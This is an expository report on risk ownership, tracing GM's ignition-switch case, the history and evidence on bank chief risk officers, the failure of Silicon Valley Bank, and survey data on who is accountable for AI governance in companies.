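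In a separate letter, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) added that in May 2004, six months before the Cobalt repairs went to committee, GM's senior recall committees had approved recalling two other models for stalling alone. If so, some of GM's most senior safety staff already treated stalling as dangerous, and the engineers' label was wrong by the company's own standards.

This criticism is persuasive, although the group was campaigning against GM at the time and Valukas had far more access to documents. It also makes ownership more important, because some people at GM may have known that stalling was dangerous, but they were not the ones deciding about the Cobalt.

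GM dismissed 15 employees and disciplined five more. In a statement carried by Automotive World, it stressed that Valukas had found no conspiracy or cover-up. Before Valukas delivered his report, the company had already appointed Jeff Boyer as vice president for vehicle safety, responsible for the safety of new designs and for recalls. Boyer reported to the head of engineering but was to give regular updates to the chief executive and the board.

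This gave people a named person to call. It also left the safety chief reporting to the person in charge of designing the cars, much like a CISO who reports to the CIO. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case and accepted an independent monitor, so outsiders checked its safety decisions for a time.

### Authority, expertise and independence

The table compares who held each risk when the arrangement was tested. Several entries are judgements, especially for computer intrusion, where companies differ a good deal.

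| Hazard | Who held the risk | Authority | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | The project leader, with a committee to approve the work | Strong: many experiments could not start without approval | Strong in genetics, weak in ecology | Partial: outside members, often from the same field |
| Computer intrusion | The CISO in name, but business managers often decided how much risk to accept | Varied: often depended on the CIO's money and staff | Strong | Weak when the CISO reported to the CIO |
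| Refinery explosions | Refinery managers | Strong inside the refinery | Weak on process safety | Weak: they also answered for costs and output |
| Ignition switch | Nobody identifiable | Spread across committees | Present in the company, but scattered | Weak: the engineers in charge of the cars judged the complaints |

A new officer was not clearly better than an existing department. The CISO brought expertise that Citicorp had lacked, but many CISOs ended up with more accountability than authority. BP's refinery managers could change almost anything in the plant but did not know what most needed changing. BP's later division came closest of the four to combining knowledge, authority and some independence, but BP set it up only after 26 deaths in two disasters.

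The biosafety committees had far more effect on what happened next than GM's committees, though both were groups of specialists who met to review other people's work. I think much of the difference came from the consequences of inaction. A biologist could not start a new experiment until the committee approved it, so delay kept people safe and gave the biologist a reason to press for a decision. GM's cars were already on the road, and people kept driving them while the committees delayed.

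This advantage depends on the committee hearing about the work beforehand. The researcher at Montana State did not ask, so the committee could not refuse the experiment.

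## Why did banks create chief risk officers?

By the early 1990s a large bank had several departments measuring risk, but nobody was responsible for adding up the results. Banks created the chief risk officer (CRO) to do that. Most accounts credit James Lam as the first person to hold the title, in 1993 at GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. GE Capital was not a bank, but large banks soon began creating similar posts.

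According to American Banker, the chief risk officer's job grew out of changes in what banks did. Their main worry had been that borrowers would not repay, which a chief credit officer handled. In the 1970s and 1980s, US policymakers relaxed the limits on the interest banks could pay depositors. A bank could now lose money by paying savers more than it earned on its old loans, so banks hired asset-liability managers to monitor the difference. In the 1990s, banks moved further into mortgage banking and fee-earning businesses, which brought other kinds of risk.

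Susan Bies, later a governor of the Federal Reserve, became the first chief risk officer of First Tennessee, a regional bank, in 1995. She recalled that it made sense to put the risk functions under one person, but First Tennessee did not go that far. The chief credit officer and the asset-liability manager, who handled the two largest financial risks, still reported to other people. Bies dealt mostly with operational risk, which means losses from human error, fraud and failed systems, and was also developing a framework for managing risk across the whole bank.

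Medium-sized banks followed in the early to mid-2000s, sometimes casually. Rodney Sloan got the task in 2006 when his chief executive said he had been reading about it and asked if Sloan was interested. Sloan said he was, but that he knew nothing about it.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose that a bank's trading desk and mortgage department could each lose $100 million in a very bad year. If their losses are unrelated, they will rarely have their worst year together, but they will if a fall in house prices would hit both. A simple formula for the bank's total loss in a very bad year is √(a² + b² + 2ρab), where a and b are the two departments' losses and ρ is the correlation, a measure of how closely the losses move together. The total is about $141 million with no correlation and $200 million with perfect correlation.

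Both departments can report their $100 million correctly without knowing ρ. No department was responsible for ρ, just as none was responsible for the links between the Air Force's computer systems.

The formula also assumes that both departments measure losses in the same way, which they often did not. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) describes the common unit that banks developed, called economic capital. It estimates the loss a bank would exceed with only a set probability over a set period, such as in one year out of 100. A bank can calculate economic capital for loans, trading and operational failures, and then combine the three. In 2003 a working group of the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from different countries agree common standards, urged supervisors to keep supporting banks' efforts to add up their risks.

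One kind of risk can also cause another. A clerk's error, which is an operational failure, can lead to a bad loan. Edward Schreiber, the CRO of Zions Bancorporation, told American Banker that before the crisis even people in the CRO's job had missed such connections and so thought their companies safer than they were.

### Fifteen banks on the eve of the crisis

The best evidence of what CROs actually did before the crisis is a study of 15 large international banks. Mikes, in *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, reports surveys and more than 50 interviews that she carried out between June 2006 and June 2007, just before credit markets seized up. She found four versions of the job:

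- A *compliance champion* kept up with new regulations and looked after the framework that set out which risks the bank had to address and who had to address them.
- A *modelling expert* built advanced models of the risks that could be put into numbers, mainly losses on loans and trading.
- A *strategic adviser* drew on long experience of the business to challenge its plans in front of the board.
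- A *strategic controller* used models to compare each business's profits with the risks it took, and so influenced where the bank put its money.

Eight of the 15 CROs were heavily involved in strategic decisions. Four were controllers and four were advisers, so a CRO could influence the board with or without elaborate models. Most of the others were still busy with compliance.

The CROs also disagreed about whether models could help with operational and strategic risks. About half thought they could, and the other half called them "not helpful". One bank's chief credit officer worried that models discouraged people from looking closely at a borrower's accounts.

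On the eve of the crisis, most of these banks had not finished the work that justified having a CRO. All of those that modelled trading risk said their models were complete, but only 30% had completed economic capital models, and 40% had completed measures of credit risk across their whole loan portfolios. The CROs were reporting on their own projects, so actual progress may have been worse. Most of the models dated from the easy credit years of 1998 to 2006, so they reflected few cases of borrowers defaulting together.

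Mikes's 2011 paper describes a trade-off at two banks, which she gives the pseudonyms Fraser Bank and Goethebank. Risk staff at Fraser Bank relied on measurement and became a distinct group of experts, but had less to say about dangers that nobody could measure. Those at Goethebank used scenarios and expert judgement, which helped them to influence the business but blurred the line between risk staff and the business. Thompson saw the same difficulty with overseers in general. Mikes thought it too early to say which kind of CRO had served the banks best.

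### Who had a CRO when the crisis came

Clifford Rossi, who became a chief risk officer (CRO) in Citigroup's consumer lending division in the early 2000s, recalled that many large banks had no CRO in 2004. Bankers called his team "the business prevention unit". In Smith Brain Trust's *The Rise of the Oft-Misunderstood CRO* (2017), he explained that a CRO might cover only lending or only interest rates. The general counsel handled compliance, and the chief operations officer handled operational risk. Many CROs reported to the chief financial officer, which he considered a clear conflict of interest.

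When the losses came, the best-known casualties had made quite different arrangements:

- Merrill Lynch had no CRO at all, according to Mikes's 2011 paper, which takes this from a trade-press article of 2008.
- Citigroup had risk officers, including Rossi's old post, but the same paper describes its risk oversight as ineffective.
- Lehman Brothers had a CRO, but its senior managers largely ignored advice they did not like, Rossi wrote in American Banker's *The Next Big Challenge for Bank Chief Risk Officers*. He says the same of the broker MF Global, which failed in 2011.
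- CIT Group, a lender to businesses, appointed its first CRO, Nancy Foster, in 2007. She told American Banker that she had to explain to many people, inside and outside the firm, what the job meant.

A former risk officer has an obvious interest in arguing that banks should have listened to risk officers. Still, other banks did better. Mikes's *Becoming the Lamp Bearer* recounts that a group of banking supervisors concluded in February 2008 that some firms had recognised and limited the growing risks, while others had not done so in time. The supervisors' report compared how firms assessed and reported risk, and giving someone the title of CRO would not have been enough to put a bank among those that acted in time.

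### What regulators required

Regulators responded by strengthening the CRO's position. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the crisis, led the Federal Reserve to write rules for large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The rules first applied to companies with at least $50 billion of assets. For companies with $100 billion or more, *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the board to have a separate risk committee with an independent chair. The CRO must report to the committee at least every quarter, and the CRO's pay must not discourage an objective view of the company's risks. Companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion face much the same rule on the CRO's reporting line.

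The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted its own standards in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards closely follow the three lines model, with "front line units" as the first line (OCC, 2023). No front-line executive may supervise the risk function.

Sir David Walker reviewed the governance of British banks for the government in 2009 and made recommendations on the chief risk officer's independence. The Basel Committee then published principles for banks worldwide, which it revised in 2015. Neither document was law, but national regulators drew on both.

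| Source | Whom the CRO reports to | Who may dismiss the CRO | What the CRO may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve rule | The board's risk committee and the chief executive | The rule does not say | No veto, but the CRO oversees the setting of company-wide limits |
| OCC standards | Sits one level below the chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board | The board or its risk committee must approve | No veto over single deals, but the risk function sets some limits and must tell the board when it disagrees with the chief executive about a major risk |
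| Walker review | The board's risk committee, alongside the chief executive or finance director | The board must agree first | No veto in the recommendation on CROs |
| Basel principles | The board or its risk committee | The board or its risk committee must approve, and the bank should announce a removal publicly | No general veto |

The Federal Reserve requires the CRO to report to both the board and the chief executive, although Rossi has described the reform as ending the line to the chief executive. A CRO can therefore go to the board but still works with the chief executive every day. The OCC's protection against dismissal is stronger, because a chief executive has to persuade the board to remove a CRO. Even so, if the head of lending wants to make a risky loan within the limits, the CRO can argue against it but cannot stop it.

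By the test of risk acceptance, the CRO usually does not own the bank's risks. Bies agreed, telling American Banker that managing risk was the duty of "every person in the organization". That makes sense for staff who thought their only job was to open accounts, but it doesn't help much with Thompson's problem of many hands. The OCC's standards help more because they direct the board and the chief executive to hold each front line unit accountable. The Federal Reserve's rule is less clear because it makes the CRO responsible for "resolving risk-management deficiencies in a timely manner", although the people who have to change what they do generally work for someone else.

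### How common the post became

Deloitte's regular surveys of financial institutions around the world found a CRO or an equivalent at about two-thirds of them in 2002 and about nine in ten by 2014. The respondents changed between surveys, and the two figures do not show how much of the rise came before the crisis. But the post was already common when the crisis began, so the lack of a CRO cannot explain most of the failures. Researchers have also tried to find out whether having a CRO made a bank safer by comparing banks.

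The job also changed. Jason Painley, the CRO of Park National Bank in Ohio and a former Federal Reserve examiner, said CROs had always asked about risk but now had to document it. Rossi thought many were spending more time with regulators than with their own colleagues, and that this took time away from improving their banks' controls.

### Who covers technology risk?

The rules defined the CRO's place in the organisation more clearly than the risks the CRO would cover. The OCC's standards name eight kinds of risk, from credit to reputation, but not technology. Banks usually treat a technology failure as operational risk, which half of the CROs in Mikes's study thought models could not help with.

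The standards treat both lending departments and departments that provide technology services as front line units, each accountable for the risks of its own activities. If the technology department runs a program that approves loans, and the program starts accepting people who cannot repay, each unit could blame the other, since the lenders chose to rely on the program and the technologists kept it running. The CRO should notice and report the losses, but the standards do not specify which unit must fix the program. The bank still has to decide that, and it may also have a CISO with a claim to part of the problem.

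The OCC's standards allow a bank to have more than one chief risk executive. This could suit a bank that wants a technology specialist, though someone would still have to combine the executives' findings.

Many CROs came from lending, but in 2017 Rossi expected banks to want people with computing backgrounds because automated lending was bringing new risks. He also argued that any organisation holding customers' personal data needed a CRO, and pointed out that Equifax, the credit-reporting company, did not have one. Equifax had recently suffered a very large data breach, but that alone is weak evidence that a CRO would have prevented it.

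### What changed in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have recently begun to loosen the rules. In October 2023, after several bank failures that year, the FDIC proposed governance and risk management standards for the banks it supervises with at least $10 billion in assets. It withdrew the proposal in March 2025. *Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (Reed, 2025) gives the agency's reasons, including that the standards were too prescriptive and confused the roles of managers and directors.

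In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its own standards from $50 billion to $700 billion (OCC, 2025), which would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight (KPMG, 2026). The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that it considered especially complex or risky. As of early September 2026, the change was not on the agency's list of final rules for the year (OCC, 2026).

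Most of the 30 banks that would drop out belong to holding companies that would still need a CRO under the Federal Reserve's rule, which was unchanged in July 2026. Their CROs would still report to the board's risk committee, but the OCC would no longer require the board to approve a CRO's dismissal. A bank could keep that protection voluntarily, though a CRO in conflict with the chief executive would be in a poor position to ask for it.

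On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh (2026), *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* described this as a move away from concerns about process and documentation. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, had told Congress in June that Washington too often "sought to eliminate rather than manage risks" after 2008, which pushed lending and other business to less regulated firms (OCC's *Comptroller Gould Testifies on Agency Activities* (2026)).

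Gould has a point about paperwork, since Rossi, who supports strong CROs, also complained about the time it took. But the first sign of a weak CRO may be a failure of process. An examiner might see that a bank has stopped sending the CRO's objections to the board long before any loan goes bad, and the new approach may make it harder to criticise the bank at that stage.

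## Did chief risk officers reduce risk?

When regulators wrote the CRO into their rules, they had little evidence that CROs made banks safer. Davies's *Reporting for duty*, published soon after the crisis, describes how some large banks were already changing whom their CROs reported to. The best-known studies since then compare American banks before and during the crisis. One found that banks with CROs held more risky derivatives, another linked strong risk functions to lower risk, and a third found that a lot depended on whom the CRO reported to.

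### Banks with CROs held more derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate. Futures and forwards, which fix the price of a later sale, have existed for centuries. Swaps, credit derivatives and privately arranged options can be riskier for a bank, because the other party may not pay and the bank may be unable to exit the contract at a fair price.

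In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin asked why banks bought so many of these newer contracts just when regulators were trying to limit risk. They examined the holdings of the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. Banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use the newer contracts but no more likely to use futures and forwards. If these banks had simply been trading more of everything, they would probably have held more of both.

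JPMorgan promoted a CRO in 2002. By 2008 its credit derivatives covered more than 20 times as much debt, based on figures in Newswise (2017). But the whole credit derivatives market grew enormously over the same period, and JPMorgan came through the crisis better than most of its rivals. The size of a bank's holdings also does not show whether it was using them to take risks or to protect itself.

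Pernell thinks many banks promoted their risk experts to satisfy new laws, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting fraud at Enron. If so, banks were partly responding to outside pressure, and are less likely to have appointed CROs only because they already planned to buy more derivatives. But a bank under pressure from shareholders to earn more might still have bought derivatives and hired someone to manage them at the same time.

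### Why an expert might add to the risk

The researchers offer two explanations. One is that risk managers wanted something other than safety. They had gained influence in the turbulent 1980s and lost some of it in the 1990s, when the economy was booming and few people feared a disaster. To show they were still useful, they began to present themselves as able to raise profits. Their new goal was to maximise "risk-adjusted return", roughly the profit a bank earns for each dollar of capital it needs to cover possible losses.

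Suppose a bank has $100 million, exactly what its models show it needs to cover its loan losses in a very bad year. It then buys credit derivatives from an insurer, which promises to pay if certain borrowers default, and the models now show that it needs only $60 million. A CRO who wanted the bank to be safer would keep the other $40 million as a cushion. A CRO who wanted the highest risk-adjusted return would press the bank to lend more until it needed all $100 million again. If the insurer then failed in a very bad year, the bank could lose $140 million and have only $100 million to cover it.

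The other explanation is that appointing a CRO made traders less careful. Dobbin and his co-authors call this "organizational licensing", after the idea in psychology that people who have shown they are fair-minded may then feel freer to do something questionable. *Licensing via Credentials*, a replication of a 2001 experiment, cites an earlier study of restaurants with dress codes. Staff were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke the code if they had already turned away a White couple for the same reason.

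The comparison with banks is loose, because the restaurant staff relied on a good record they had earned themselves, whereas in a bank the chief executive appoints the CRO and the traders become less careful. Pernell also suggests a simpler reason: creating a senior risk post led everyone else to believe that someone was already dealing with risk. Either would explain why a manager might stop checking a trade that looked a little too large.

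The explanation that traders became less careful is less certain than the link between CROs and derivatives, because records of what banks held are not direct evidence of how careful traders were. Still, if a new risk officer catches fewer bad trades than the traders used to avoid on their own, naming a risk owner leaves the bank worse off, even if the officer is competent and works hard.

Neither explanation easily accounts for Canada, where many banks also appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wondered whether Canadian CROs had different aims or whether chief executives and large investors controlled them better.

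### Banks with stronger risk functions

Most of the evidence in favour of CROs comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They did not simply ask whether a bank had a CRO. They built an index of how strong its risk function was, from six facts in its public filings:

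- whether it had a CRO or someone equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The study measured danger mainly by "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7%. The study then compared each bank's index with its tail risk a year later, allowing for differences such as size, profits and bad loans.

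Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index, a typical difference between banks, had 5% to 13% lower tail risk, depending on the method. Their average loss on a very bad day would be about 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. The improvement is modest, and a bank could easily still fail.

The gap was wider for some other measures in 2007 and 2008. Banks with a high index before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of these differences, because comparing banks in just two years may not account for other differences between them.

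It is hard to tell whether strong risk functions made banks cautious or cautious banks built strong risk functions. Ellul and Yerramilli examined how banks responded to Russia's 1998 financial crisis, which caused heavy losses. The banks that suffered most did not strengthen their risk functions more than others did, and they continued to score lower on the risk management index. This suggests that some banks had a lasting taste for risk and dislike of restraint.

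To rule out permanent differences in culture as the explanation, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in different years. Tail risk was still lower after a bank's risk function became stronger. But after a scare, a bank's leaders might appoint a powerful CRO and sell its riskiest assets at the same time. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes in attitude to risk could not explain the whole result, although Ellul and Yerramilli admit that their effect is very difficult to separate from that of a stronger risk function.

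The index also relies on estimated pay for most CROs, because companies only have to publish the pay of their five best-paid executives. The sample covers companies that were bank holding companies in 2007, which leaves out investment banks such as Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch.

### The CRO's boss

If a CRO's strength matters, it is likely to depend partly on whom the CRO reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined how 372 US banks organised their risk management in 2006. They measured the return on each bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 38%.

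Having a CRO on the executive board made no significant difference to share returns. For a smaller group of 85 mostly larger banks, the researchers also knew whether the CRO reported to the board of directors or to the chief executive. Compared with a $100 investment in an otherwise similar bank that had neither arrangement, the same investment would have left an investor with about $24 more if the CRO reported to the board and about $28 less if the CRO reported to the chief executive.

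An earlier draft, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2010), suggests why. Chief executives' pay and prestige often grow with the bank, so they may play down warnings that would slow its growth. Share options can make this worse, because the holder gains if a gamble pays off but loses only the value of the options if it fails.

These effects are very large, but they come from very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a CRO who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. Another 20 had a CRO on the executive board who apparently reported to someone else or whose reporting line the researchers could not find. With groups this small, one or two unusual banks could change the result. One of the researchers also worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, which may have made him somewhat sympathetic to stronger CROs.

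The same study also found that banks with a board risk committee did worse, other things being equal, unless the committee met often. By the study's main estimates, a committee had to meet about six or seven times a year to offset this disadvantage. The true number is uncertain, but the result suggests that some banks set up committees that did very little.

### Do the studies conflict?

They measured different things, so most of the conflict disappears when they are set side by side.

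| Study | What differed between banks | Measure of the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | Whether there was a CRO | Types of derivatives held, 1995–2010 | More of the newer contracts at banks with a CRO |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Strength of the whole risk function | Falls in share price on the worst days, 1995–2010 | Smaller falls at banks with a stronger function |
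| Aebi and colleagues | Whom the CRO reported to | Share returns, July 2007 to December 2008 | Better if the CRO reported to the board, worse if to the chief executive |

A bank could appoint a CRO, buy more swaps and become safer if the swaps protected it against a rise in interest rates. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more derivatives trading did not have higher tail risk, which weakens the assumption that more derivatives always meant more danger. But they measured tail risk from share prices, which reflect only the risks that investors know about, and investors missed many risks before 2007.

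They also found that banks with large derivatives businesses already tended to have stronger risk functions. Some banks may therefore have hired a CRO because they traded derivatives heavily, rather than trading more because they had a CRO. This is probably the best objection to blaming CROs for the growth in trading.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), an early draft, reported that banks with strong risk functions traded fewer derivatives, but in the 2012 version the link was no longer statistically significant. Neither version found the increase in derivatives that Pernell and her colleagues did, though the index of risk-function strength measured much more than whether a bank had a CRO.

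The results consistently show that the title alone made little difference. By 2008 all 72 banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a CRO or someone equivalent, up from 40% in 1994. Across the whole period, the CRO was an executive officer in only about 40% of the yearly records and among the five best-paid executives in about 20%. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a finding by Keys and colleagues that mortgages made by lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers defaulted less often.

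Ellul (2015), in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, reviewed the research and concluded that a strong risk function can limit extreme losses if it suits the bank's business model and culture. That condition is important because a powerful CRO whose goal is to use every spare dollar of capital would score well on the index and still push the bank towards its limits.

### When the law required a CRO

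The Dodd-Frank Act required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. Such thresholds can help separate cause from effect, because a bank just above one must do something that a bank just below it need not. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a 2019 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses them as a natural experiment.

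The study compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, before and after the law passed. It also compared banks just above each limit with banks just below it. Risk fell after the law passed, but the study found no sign that risk committees or CROs caused the fall.

This is better evidence about cause than the earlier comparisons, but it applies mostly to banks near the limits. Many large banks already had a CRO by 2010, so the law cannot have forced very many to appoint one. A bank that appoints a CRO only because it must may also give the person little power, a possibility that Ellul and Yerramilli's index was meant to detect. The result gives good reason to doubt that requiring the post is enough, but much less reason to doubt that a powerful CRO can help.

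Good oversight may not always reduce risk. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) developed a theory of why a board's risk committee can be valuable to shareholders even if the bank remains just as risky. Banks make money by taking risks, and a bank that trusts its controls might reasonably take more. This may suit shareholders better than depositors and taxpayers, who could also lose money if the bank fails. One of the researchers chairs a bank's board and another advises financial institutions. That doesn't make them wrong, but it suggests they know the banks' point of view best.

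JPMorgan again shows how hard it is to judge CROs by results. In 2012 it lost $6 billion through a flawed trading strategy in London, despite having a CRO and a board risk committee. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) took the loss as a sign that they do not. But the loss did not threaten the bank's survival, and nobody can count the trades its risk staff prevented.

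### Goldman Sachs and two British banks

Goldman Sachs's head of risk, Craig Broderick, reported to the chief financial officer, David Viniar, an arrangement that Rossi, the former Citigroup risk officer, would have criticised. Yet Goldman lost less on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) than most of its peers.

Viniar told the journalist Joe Nocera, for the New York Times Magazine's *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), that Goldman's daily figures in December 2006 showed its mortgage business had lost money for ten days in a row. Viniar called together about 15 people, including risk managers and senior traders, and they spent about three hours reviewing the firm's positions. They decided to reduce its exposure to mortgages, well before most other banks did.

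Reporting to Viniar, Goldman's finance chief, did not seem to weaken the risk staff, because he had the authority to act and wanted to hear about small losses. Goldman also valued its holdings every day, so traders could not easily hide a fall in price. At another bank with the same reporting line, a finance chief worried about the next quarter's profits might have suppressed the warning.

This account covers one decision and comes from the man who made it. Goldman also had government support later in the crisis. Protecting the firm from losses was not the same as protecting its customers, and in 2010 Goldman paid $550 million to settle the SEC's claim that it had misled investors about a mortgage investment.

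Some risk managers have to earn their influence. For *How do risk managers become influential?* (2015), Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo studied risk managers over five years at two British banks, which they call Saxon Bank and Anglo Bank. The two risk departments had similar formal standing, but Saxon's became involved in important decisions across the bank, while Anglo's had little influence outside its own specialism.

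Hall and his colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the risk managers designed and used their tools, such as reports and forecasts. Influential risk managers adapted these tools with the help of the people who would use them, and explained the results in person. For example, a head of lending would be more likely to use a model of how a recession would affect loans to shops if it helped with a question that lenders already ask, and if the risk manager explained in person why the results had changed.

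The study covers two banks and measures risk managers' influence rather than bank safety. Influential risk managers can still misjudge risks. Working closely with lenders also raises the problem Mikes found at Goethebank, where risk staff gained influence but became harder to distinguish from the business. Still, the study helps explain why rules about reporting lines may achieve less than regulators hope, since a rule can let a CRO speak to the board without ensuring that the directors understand.

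### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Established post-crisis rules required a parent company of its size to have a CRO, but the previous CRO had left the role in April 2022, and a successor did not start until around the end of the year.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. When it announced that it had sold some of them at a loss, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Interest rate risk was familiar, and banks have had specialists to watch it since the 1980s.

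The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023 blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure on the bank's directors and managers as well as the Federal Reserve's own supervisors. The bank had broken its internal limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 it responded to one breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. The review also found that executives' pay depended on short-term profits and share returns, and not on how well they managed risk.

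The vacant CRO post does not explain the bank's problems very well, because the breaches began years before the CRO left and the bank bought many of the bonds while she was there. The vacancy probably mattered more in 2022, when rates were rising and managers were deciding whether to protect the bank or its profits. A strong CRO might have objected to the new assumptions, but judging by the bank's record, its leaders might not have listened.

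The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, according to the company's annual statement to shareholders. In Aebi and colleagues' study, more frequent meetings were associated with better returns, but a committee may also meet often because the bank is in trouble. Despite the extra meetings, the committee did not persuade the managers to deal with the bonds in time.

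## Who is responsible for AI risk in companies that use AI?

Most companies that use AI are not subject to rules like those that made large banks appoint a chief risk officer. They have had to decide for themselves who owns AI risk, and some have not assigned it to anyone. Many use software that another company built, such as a program that screens job applications or a chatbot that answers customers. Evidence about who owns AI risk in these companies comes mostly from surveys, which often contradict one another.

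The most detailed breakdown is by IANS, which sells security research, and Artico Search, which recruits security executives. They asked 514 chief information security officers which executive was primarily accountable for AI governance, meaning the rules and decisions about how the company uses AI. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) gives the answers by company size.

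| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | Most common owner | Other owners reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | CISO, 26% | CIO, 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | CIO, 38% | CISO, 11% |
| $10 billion and above | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI, 22% | CIO, 18%; CISO, 7% |

In all three groups, between 15% and 19% of CISOs said that no single executive was accountable. (*Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) gives the lower figure as 14%.) Boards had done less, with only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others having a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

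Chief AI officers lead at the largest companies by only about 16 answers to the CIO's 13, so the CIO would have come first if two of those 16 people had chosen the CIO instead. The evidence is much stronger for the CIO's lead in the middle group and for the fall in the CISO's share as companies grow. The three posts together account for only 47% of answers at the largest companies. Even after allowing for companies with no owner, about a third of respondents there must have chosen somebody else, perhaps the head of risk, law or data.

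CISOs should know whether they are responsible for AI risk. Their answers about the rest of the company are less reliable, since a CISO may not know that the board recently gave AI to the legal department. Companies without a CISO are missing from the survey, and they may be the least likely to have an owner for AI. The question also asked only who was accountable, so the answers don't show whether that person could stop a project.

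### Job titles and the power to say no

*Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026) surveyed senior managers at 351 organisations in six regions. Most of the managers worked at organisations that already used AI. They described the highest-ranking AI governance role in their organisation, if it had one. Only 22 organisations (6%) had placed that role among their top executives. In 95 it belonged to a vice president or director, and in 43 it was a committee without a formal leader.

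The managers also described what the holder of the role could do:

- In 58 organisations (17%), the holder could approve or veto AI systems.
- In 113 (32%), the holder gave advice that carried some weight.
- In 56 (16%), the job covered only documentation and compliance.
- In 39 (11%), the role was symbolic.

The other 85 were unsure or gave no usable answer, in many cases probably because they had no such role. The share with a risk owner may be higher than 17%, since someone without an AI title, such as a head of lending, may have full control over a lending program. But the result does suggest that most people with AI governance titles are advisers.

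The most common answer, from 79 managers, was that they were not sure whom the role reported to, even though the researchers had looked for people who knew how their organisation was run. The next most common answer was the CRO, with 48, and 32 managers named the CIO or chief technology officer (CTO).

The researchers also found many of the organisations by searching websites and job advertisements for phrases such as "responsible AI lead", and asked recipients to pass the questionnaire on. This method probably over-represents organisations with AI roles, so the share with a veto may be even lower elsewhere.

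IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders, gives a very different impression. It found that 76% of organisations had a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. Half of all large organisations are unlikely to have created a new executive post in 12 months. Some probably gave the title to an existing data or technology chief, and IBM may have surveyed a different mix of organisations each year. Nearly half of the 351 organisations in the other study had fewer than 250 employees, and small organisations rarely need an executive for one technology. IBM also sells AI consulting, so it has a commercial interest in the post.

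IBM used the title loosely in a later survey, *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026), whose 1,667 "chief AI officers" include heads of AI, chief data and AI officers, and others with similar jobs. Only 18% fully controlled decisions about AI investment. Some 73% had defined where human oversight was compulsory, and 61% said that the right to make decisions about AI was clearly defined and consistently applied. Just 31% considered clear thresholds for stopping an AI project critical to success.

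IBM asked about business value more than risk, but a chief AI officer who does not control the money is in much the same position as an Air Force CIO who could not pay for Yokota's new equipment. An IBM executive made a similar point in the study's foreword, writing that the results these officers answer for often depend on other people's decisions.

CIOs and CTOs described the same problem in IBM (2026), a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives. Two-thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and seven in ten said that teams around the business were introducing technology faster than the IT department could track it. Their organisations had an average of 54 incidents in a year involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. IBM counted anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct, so many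 incidents were small, but 17% took more than four hours to contain.

### Why the surveys disagree

Directors and executives tend to disagree about who is responsible for AI. Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises on executive pay, surveyed 108 directors and executives (Gerut, *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree*, Fortune, April 2026). Among directors, 90% thought that responsibility for leading AI belonged to the top executives and the people who report to them. Among executives, 32% named the top executives as a group, 22% the level below them, 27% the heads of individual businesses, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and law.

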